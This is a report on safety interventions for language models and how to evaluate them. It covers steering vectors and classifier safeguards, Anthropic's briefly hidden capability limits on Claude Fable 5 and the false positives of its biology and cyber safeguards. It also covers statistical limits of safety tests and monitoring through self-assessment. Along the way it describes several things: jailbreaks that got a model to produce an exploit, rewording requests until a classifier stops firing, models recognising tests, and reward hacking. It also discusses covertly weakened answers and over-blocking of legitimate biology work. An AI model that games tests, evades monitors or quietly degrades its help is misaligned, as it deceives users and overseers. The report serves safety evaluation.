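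At a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, a million ordinary coding requests would set off 7,000 alarms, so the software's response to an alarm matters a great deal. Google has put probes based on this work into user-facing Gemini products. Kramár and colleagues call the response only a "misuse mitigation" and don't say whether Gemini steers, blocks or reroutes. Their error rates come from test sets, some built from real traffic, and don't measure how the deployed probes perform.

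### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of approved partners. Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights but more safeguards, went to the general public. In the launch announcement, Anthropic said that classifiers would check for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers. The older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer those requests instead, and the user would see a notice.

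Anthropic disclosed another safeguard only in the system card, a 319-page document on the model's testing and risks. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage. When users asked for help with developing frontier models, such as designing AI chips or building systems to train large models, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively, and Anthropic would not tell them. Anthropic listed the methods as "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". All three are inference-time interventions. The first changes the input, the second changes the activations, and the third usually adds a small adapter. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

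Anthropic intended this intervention to reduce the model's abilities, whereas researchers who steer models against harmful text try to keep those abilities intact and count any loss as damage. In the current version of its *System Card* (2026), the company explains that it worries about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, but they do little to stop a developer willing to break them.

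Anthropic published very little about how well the hidden version worked. The 0.03% is an estimate of the share of requests it would affect, and doesn't measure how much worse the answers became. Neither the passage Willison quotes nor the account Anthropic kept in the revised card compares answers with and without the safeguard. Anthropic introduced its original list of methods with "such as", so it isn't clear whether steering vectors were in use at launch.

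In the revised card's section on model welfare, Anthropic describes the first version as a "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, and the model showed apparent distress. Anthropic then tracked distress through outward signs and internal probes, and found no more in the launched version than in the unsafeguarded model. The reasoning failures resemble those seen when researchers steer open models too strongly, but Anthropic doesn't identify the method behind them.

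### The reversal

Protests began within hours of the release. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. By the next day, Anthropic had told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." On 11 June the company replaced the description in the system card.

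Anthropic now handles requests that the classifier flags the same way as those about cybersecurity or biology. In its apps, the newest Opus model answers and the user sees a notice. For developers who connect their own software to Claude, Anthropic blocks the request by default and gives a reason, but they can choose to have another model answer. The reversal therefore replaced steering with rerouting and blocking, as well as adding a notice. For the couple of days before that, Fable 5 may have been the most prominent product to use steering vectors as a safeguard.

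### Should users be told?

Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation at length in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard. Someone who sees a notice each time the classifier fires can reword a request until the notice stops appearing. If each new wording has a 10% chance of getting through, this takes ten attempts on average, and the person knows which one worked. To resist this, a company has to make the classifier cover many similar wordings, so it also catches more harmless requests. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, and Anthropic said this had let it release the model quickly with very few false positives, though it didn't give a rate.

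The reasoning is sound, but secrecy probably offers less protection in this field than in most. A developer can run the training code Claude writes and measure how fast it is, or ask another model the same question. Anthropic had also publicly announced that the safeguard existed, so a serious competitor would have known to check.

The critics' first complaint was about trust. A user who got a poor answer about AI development could no longer tell an ordinary mistake from a deliberate one. Without a notice, that user might have spent days building on bad advice instead of trying another model. Suspicion would also have spread well beyond the 0.03% of traffic, since anyone working near the subject had reason to wonder about their answers. Goldman reports that Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, told his followers it was "appalling" to lose access in such an underhand way. People who test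 Claude's abilities for research might also have measured the safeguard without knowing it.

Other critics objected to the effect on competition. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the "secret sabotage" supported the claim that AI companies exaggerate dangers to protect a monopoly. Will Brown of the startup Prime Intellect complained in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic seemed to trust nobody else to do AI research.

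Anthropic's motive is hard to determine because the policy fit both its safety argument and its commercial interest. The notice addresses the complaint about trust but not the one about competition, since Fable 5 still won't do the work. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

Willison also believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. Response steering may be a partial precedent, because Anthropic's 2025 description of it doesn't mention telling the user. But when response steering adds instructions to a request for malware, the user probably gets a refusal or an obviously cautious answer. The Fable 5 safeguard is harder to defend because it produced a weaker answer that users could mistake for the model's best effort.

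### False alarms from the visible safeguards

When Anthropic announced the reversal, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. At launch, it had said that the safeguards visible from the start would sometimes catch harmless requests because it had tuned them conservatively to release the model sooner. It said these safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

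The rate of interruptions depended heavily on the type of work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks done by typing commands, a safeguard interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, and Opus 4.8 finished them. Some of those tasks may involve security, so some interruptions may have been correct under the classifier's rules. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 by itself. The interruptions lowered Fable 5's score fairly little because Opus 4.8, the older model, was nearly as good at the tasks, whereas outright refusals would have lowered it much more.

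Anthropic soon made the cybersecurity classifier stricter. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide an exploit. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The models returned on 1 July with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

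Detection also reduces users' privacy. Anthropic stores all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find new attacks and partly to reduce false alarms. The Decoder reports that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the model because of this data retention.

### Loosening the biology safeguard

Biology users had the most to complain about because Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes a running joke about the over-blocking, including one user's remark that Fable 5 still wouldn't explain how babies are made. It also describes sessions that stopped in the middle of a task.

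Useful work can be hard to tell apart from dangerous work. Producing a live vaccine, for example, means growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the broad block as a way to release the model for other uses weeks or months earlier. In the meantime, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier.

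The 7 August update cut biology-related fallbacks from Fable 5 to the less capable Opus 5 by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Most questions about lab results, symptoms or school biology should now reach Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional drug development unless researchers get special access.

The 85% figure measures the drop in fallbacks, which could also happen if the classifier missed more dangerous requests. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rate for either version. Fable 5 answers more biology questions than before, but Anthropic still reroutes the rest to a weaker model instead of steering the stronger one.

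## What evidence would show that a method works outside controlled tests?

Companies mostly publish how often a safeguard acts, and researchers publish how a steered model performs on fixed sets of prompts. Neither figure measures how much the method reduces the harmful text that real users receive. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. Some evaluations of inference-time interventions have turned out to be unsound, and their mistakes help show what better evidence would need.

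### Scoring that the defence can't distort

Nutfullin and colleagues found one such mistake in their own earlier experiments. Their scoring rule counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any word from a list that included "harmful", "unsafe" and "unethical". One of the defences told the model to reason, before answering, about whether the request asked for "harmful, illegal, or unethical content". If a model followed this instruction by writing that the request was not harmful, illegal or unethical, and then answered it, the rule would still record a refusal.

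One audit covered 28,000 stored answers to harmless questions about pictures, from eight models in seven set-ups. A rule for detecting refusals had flagged 7,532 of them, or 27%. A language model then judged nearly all the flagged answers and a tenth of the others. Based on its labels, there were an estimated 138 or so real refusals, and the rule had flagged 54.6 times that number. Of the flagged answers that the judge considered ordinary answers, 90% came from set-ups with a reasoning instruction, and almost all of those answers repeated the instruction's wording.

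When the judge labelled 580 answers twice, its verdicts matched 95.3% of the time, but it seldom called the same answer a refusal both times. The figure of 138 is therefore rough, and small differences between set-ups mean little. Still, the judge's errors could explain the gap only if it had missed thousands of refusals.

On harmful requests, the same error makes a defence look good, because the rule counted any answer containing a refusal word as safe. Adding two defensive prompts raised the safety score in 27 of 32 combinations of model and test. Some of that gain may be real, but the rule cannot separate it from the echo. In a sample of 246 answers to attacks, the rule labelled 72 as harmful and the judge labelled 43, but only 30 were labelled harmful by both. The defence produced the rule's errors, so they don't cancel out when scores with and without it are compared, as errors common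 to both largely would.

Keyword scoring survives because it is free and instant. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a list of 30 refusal phrases as its main measure for about 215,000 answers, though it reports a language model's verdicts as well. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) dropped keyword scorers after frequent errors in pilot runs and checked other judges against human labels, using Cohen's kappa:

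$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which judge and human agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If chance agreement is 50%, a judge that agrees with the human 90% of the time gets a kappa of 0.8. The HarmBench judge reached 0.8 in one comparison and 0.64 in another, while the ShieldLM judge got 0.34.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that the choice of judge can change the conclusion about whether a jailbreak works. Judges agreed better with people when they first checked whether the model refused and then rated how specific and convincing the answer was, rather than giving a single verdict.

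Even a good automated judge's ratings need to be compared with human ratings of answers produced under the defence being tested. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) studied defences for models that read images and found that some outputs were echoes that neither answered nor refused. The standard instructions for judging refusals had no category for these outputs, so the study had to add a rule. A steering vector that makes a model add caveats or change the subject could create similar cases.

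### Checking that the test ran

Nutfullin and colleagues also threw out three of the seven attack tests in their archive, two of them for faults that a table of scores would not have revealed. In one, only 360 of 2,000 items had a picture, and the software sent the rest as plain text without warning. In the other, the supposedly optimised attack patch was a random rectangle.

Errors in evaluation code can also invalidate a whole study. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, compared five set-ups, from no defence to several kinds of steering, on seven open models. Such side-by-side comparisons are scarce, so people would want to rely on this one. In November 2026, five months after publication, Mitra added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code leave the empirical results unsupported. The rest of the paper is unchanged, so anyone who skips the note can still copy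 the original figures from the abstract.

A few simple checks would catch many evaluation errors. A tester can confirm that the scoring code flags answers already known to be harmful, and that steering at strength zero reproduces the original model's output. Storing every answer as the user would see it allows others to judge it again later. Publishing the code lets a second team repeat the work.

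In a product, the equivalent check is whether the safeguard is on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers didn't run on those chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Tests of the classifiers themselves would not have found this. A company needs to log which interventions ran in each conversation and at what strength.

### How many tests are enough?

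Suppose a steered model gets 200 harmful requests and answers none of them. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent tests is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A method that fails on 1.5% of requests has about a 5% chance of passing 200 independent tests without a failure. So at the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect score on 200 requests can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 1.5%. For a perfect score on $n$ requests, $3/n$ is a close approximation of the highest failure rate that can't be ruled out.

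| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The first row applies to SafeSteer's zeros, if each of them came from about 40 questions. The last row shows how many tests without a failure it takes to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000. With one failure, the same claim requires about 47,000 tests.

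Attackers can try repeatedly, so even a 1.5% success rate can let many of them through. If each attempt had an independent 1.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

This arithmetic holds only if the tests are independent. Combining 30 jailbreaks with 1,000 questions gives 30,000 prompts but only 30 attack ideas, and a new idea could succeed every time. The limit also applies only to the kind of prompt tested. A perfect score on 30,000 ordinary requests is weak evidence that the method would stop determined attackers, who write very unusual prompts.

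### Rare harm and false alarms

Harmful requests make up about half, or at least a substantial share, of most test sets, but only a small share of real traffic. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It will flag 90 harmful conversations and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about 1.8% of its alarms will be correct, even though both of its error rates look good.

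If steering turns on only when the detector fires, it affects about 55 harmless conversations for every harmful one. That could be acceptable if steering barely alters harmless answers, but not if it turns most of them into refusals. On a test set that is half harmful, the same detector would be right 99% of the time when it fires, so developers have to recalculate this figure using the share of harmful conversations they expect in the product.

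Anthropic faced an extreme version of this problem when it searched its records for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a first scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those, and the search ended with four incidents, all already known. Most of the flags weren't mistakes, because the first scan screened for internet access rather than break-ins, but Claude still had to review more than two million transcripts per incident.

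An earlier search had missed one of the four because it never covered the relevant transcripts. A detector's recall figure normally leaves out this kind of miss because it counts only the conversations the detector was given.

### Attacks and conversations outside the training data

Splitting prompts randomly between training and test sets puts the same jailbreak templates in both. Testers should instead leave whole types of attack out of training and test on those. Lowet and Kurzeja's first adapters were trained on jailbreaks and did poorly on types that weren't in the training data, which a random split could have hidden. Testing only on harmful requests without a jailbreak is weaker still. Goyal and Daumé III showed that steering that looked harmless on such requests weakened resistance to jailbreaks.

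Some testers should know how the defence works and have time to adapt their attacks to it. Both spotlighting and CounterSteer looked safer against fixed attacks than against attackers who adapted.

When attackers adapt, the effort they need to evade safeguards is often more informative than their success rate. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer whose red team, a group hired to attack the system, estimates this effort. The developer then uses the estimate to model how much the AI would help someone cause harm. The result depends on guesses about how many people would try and how persistent they would be, but the developer at least states those guesses.

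The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the red team finds attacks. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an automated attacker that could match all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed in October, after a comparison with bounties for its biological-weapons classifiers. An automated attacker can repeat the same search on a steered and an unsteered model, which human volunteers can't easily do. A company should still use both, because people may find attacks that the software misses.

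Two comparisons help show why a method works. The first replaces the steering vector with a random vector of the same length, applied at the same layers and tokens. If the random vector suppresses as much harmful text, the chosen direction does not explain the effect, which may come from disturbing the model in general. Harabor and colleagues' backdoor experiment failed this comparison. The second replaces steering with a well-written safety prompt, placed where it works best.

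Methods need separate tests for conversation length and language. A safety prompt that works at the top of a short chat can fail once tens of thousands of tokens follow it, and a conversation can go wrong before an intervention starts. Anthropic has tested the second case with real conversations about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles, which users shared through its feedback button. A newer Claude model continues a conversation that an older one sometimes handled badly. The newer model treats the old replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes changing course harder. This test doesn't measure how often conversations go wrong, but it could also be used to evaluate a steering method.

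A gate with a threshold fitted on English text may fire too often in one language and hardly at all in another. If 90% of the attacks in a test are in English, a gate that catches 95% of those and 20% of the rest still catches 87.5% overall. Developers should report recall and false positives separately for each language the product supports.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down. Researchers found the suspicion by examining the model's activations with interpretability tools.

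The problem has probably grown. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the later Claude Mythos 5.2 scored high for test-awareness in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. A high score meant that internal signs of awareness were connected to something the model did. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the safety results for the effect of awareness. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

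Developers can compare how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations with how often it does so in real traffic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison and treats a high rate as a sign that the evaluation is contrived. It also cautions that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it. Some awareness may be useful in jailbreak tests, because a model that detects an attack may be better at resisting it.

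Whether a test result carries over to real use also depends on what makes the model suspect it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that if the task itself causes the suspicion, the same task should cause it in real use, so the result may still carry over, but it may not if the cause is an artificial environment. The UK AI Security Institute collected records of its own staff using Claude Code, a coding agent, to compare with its evaluations.

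Comparing a steered and an unsteered model on the same prompts removes only some of this bias. The unsteered model may already behave better because it recognises the test, which leaves little harmful text to suppress and makes the method look weaker than it is. Steering may also change how readily the model recognises a test, so researchers need to measure this recognition in both versions.

### Replaying real conversations

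*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method for testing a model on real conversations before release. The researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each off after a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving users about tool use. The researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at its post-release results, then graded its real conversations in the same way.

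The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four models. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, the replays predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the categories where OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also gave a prediction, the replays were right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts were right 54% of the time. The models showed signs of test-awareness about as often in replays as in real traffic, and much more often in ordinary evaluations.

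Predicting the exact rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model worked about as well overall as the replays. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", a form of gaming the training reward that OpenAI had first seen in GPT-5.1. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, especially in how tools behaved, rather than to changes in what users asked.

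A developer could test an intervention with a design already used for new models, by having one model continue each conversation twice, once with steering on and once with it off. Both replies would follow the same history, so any consistent difference between them would come from the steering. Researchers outside the company could run a weaker version of the test on WildChat, a public collection of chats that Williams and colleagues found informative.

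A replay stops after one reply, though, so it can't show what users do next. Someone who gets a refusal may rephrase the request, give up or go to another model. The OpenAI data also excluded business customers and conversations with file attachments, which may include some of the harder cases.

### Trials on live traffic

The least risky live test is a shadow deployment, in which users see only the normal answer. Anthropic ran one for its probe-and-classifier system. Testing a gate this way takes little more than logging when it would have fired. Steering requires generating a second, hidden answer, which roughly doubles the computation. With an agent, the hidden copy also needs simulated tools so that it doesn't take real actions, such as sending a second email.

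A staged release then turns the method on for perhaps 1% of accounts, and later 10%. This limits the damage from a bad setting and lets the company spot a jump in refusals or complaints early. Comparing only the weeks before and after the release is a poor way to show a benefit, because traffic changes too. In the OpenAI study, misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt were part of the reason. Anthropic changed the safeguards on Fable 5 several times in its first two months, so a before-and-after comparison would have mixed several effects.

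A company can test steering by randomly assigning some accounts to receive it and comparing them with the rest over the same weeks. It should assign accounts rather than single conversations, because otherwise an attacker could resend a request until it landed in the group without steering. Both groups can keep the existing safeguards so that no one is left unprotected.

Such a trial must be large when harm is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and steering halves that rate, the trial needs about 470,000 conversations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The real number would be higher because conversations from the same account resemble one another. The estimate also assumes perfect detection of harm. With the detector from the earlier example and no further checking, each group would need about 39 million conversations because false alarms would obscure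 the difference. If people or a much better judge reviewed every alarm, about 520,000 conversations per group would be enough, and each group would produce about 2,650 alarms to review.

The outcome measure must be independent of the gate that triggers the steering. Suppose the gate catches 90 of 100 harmful conversations and the company also uses it to count harmful answers. The ten conversations it missed would be counted as harmless, and the company could report complete success. A separate judge should score random samples from the groups with and without the intervention, including conversations where the gate didn't fire, without knowing which group each came from. It should also score unnecessary refusals and caveats.

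Researchers should compare everyone assigned to each group and check separately what each person received. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examines transcripts from a randomised trial of a career-reflection chatbot to see whether the chatbot followed its instructions. Of the 222 people assigned to the chatbot across two studies, 37 never began a conversation. In a steering trial, counting only the conversations where the gate activated steering would leave out the attacks it missed.

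Outside evaluators could check the results. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. With that kind of access, an evaluator could choose the outcome measure before a trial begins and publish the result even if steering failed.

### The nearest thing to a field trial

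There appears to be no published field trial in which a company randomly assigned real users to an inference-time intervention against harmful text and measured the harm that followed, though companies may have run such trials privately. The closest published work, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), used steering to make a chatbot friendlier or colder, rather than less harmful, and studied the effect on people.

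Researchers trained a vector for relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming feelings and showing interest in the user, and applied it to Llama-3.1-70B at five strengths between −1 and 1. In a preliminary study with 297 people, the behaviour rose steadily with strength and the text stayed coherent. The researchers then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the strengths for four weeks of short conversations every weekday. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later.

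People didn't respond to the steering as steadily as the model did. They liked moderately friendly versions best and were put off by the most intense ones. In the first session, people found the friendlier models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had fallen to 4. Friendlier models also made people more attached, and a month of use brought no clear benefit to their wellbeing. A one-session test would have overstated the friendlier models' appeal and missed how attachment grew.

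The trials show that researchers can steer a fairly large model for thousands of people over several weeks and randomise the steering strength, but they provide no evidence about suppressing harmful text. Kirk and colleagues recruited the participants, gave them topics and monitored them for safety, and none of the participants had a reason to attack the model.

### Self-assessment as a measuring instrument

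A real trial would need a cheap way to find harmful conversations among millions. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes one that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each of Claude's replies, the software adds a short hidden instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then records whether the request was potentially harmful, the kind of harm, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence reason.

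The model has already processed the conversation, so it can reuse its cache and write only a few more tokens. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the added computation at under 2%.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of potentially harmful conversations and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. All three figures compare self-assessment with a stronger model prompted to classify the same conversations, not with human judgement. If that classifier catches only 80% of harmful conversations and self-assessment finds none of the rest, self-assessment's real recall is about 62%. Some of the "false" positives may also be harm that the classifier missed. 凤凰网 reports that a stronger Claude model taught Fable 5 to make these assessments, so the two models could easily miss the same kinds of harm.

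The 1% is also too high for counting rare harm directly. With 100 harmful conversations in a million, self-assessment would flag 78 of them and about 10,000 harmless ones. A researcher can try to correct for this by estimating the true rate $p$ from the flagged share $q$, the recall $r$ and the false-positive rate $f$:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

But this estimate is very sensitive to $f$. If the false-positive rate were really 1.01%, the formula would give about 230 harmful conversations instead of 100, and if it were 0.99%, the answer would be negative. Self-assessment is better suited to choosing which conversations people should read. Reading a random sample of the unflagged ones as well would let them estimate how many harmful conversations it misses.

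Zhang and colleagues say the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods hadn't identified. According to 凤凰网, one business customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse. Anthropic looks for accounts with repeated high-priority flags, which greatly reduces the effect of scattered false alarms. This would help less with a security researcher whose harmless work always looks suspicious.

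Self-assessment did much worse as a live block, lowering attack success only from 79% to 54%. The explanation in the Chinese report, as with the Fable 5 safeguard, is that attackers can learn from a visible block but not from a silent flag. This is a good reason to use self-assessment for measurement, as long as nothing the user sees depends on its result.

O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a jailbreak that gets a model to help may also affect its judgement of the conversation. A small external classifier is less able to interpret the conversation, but the jailbreak wasn't designed to fool it. The cases of misuse found only by self-assessment show that the model often recognises harm after helping with it, but they don't show how often it fails to. O’Shei expects companies to keep both kinds of check.

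In a steering trial, the objection is more serious. The assessment reuses a cache that steering has altered, and the vector may still be acting while the model writes its assessment. A vector that makes the model more cautious could lead it to flag more conversations, making the method seem to increase harm. Researchers would have to run the transcripts through an unsteered copy of the model or a different model. Processing every conversation again would lose most of the computation saved by reusing the cache, but they could limit this to a random sample from each group.
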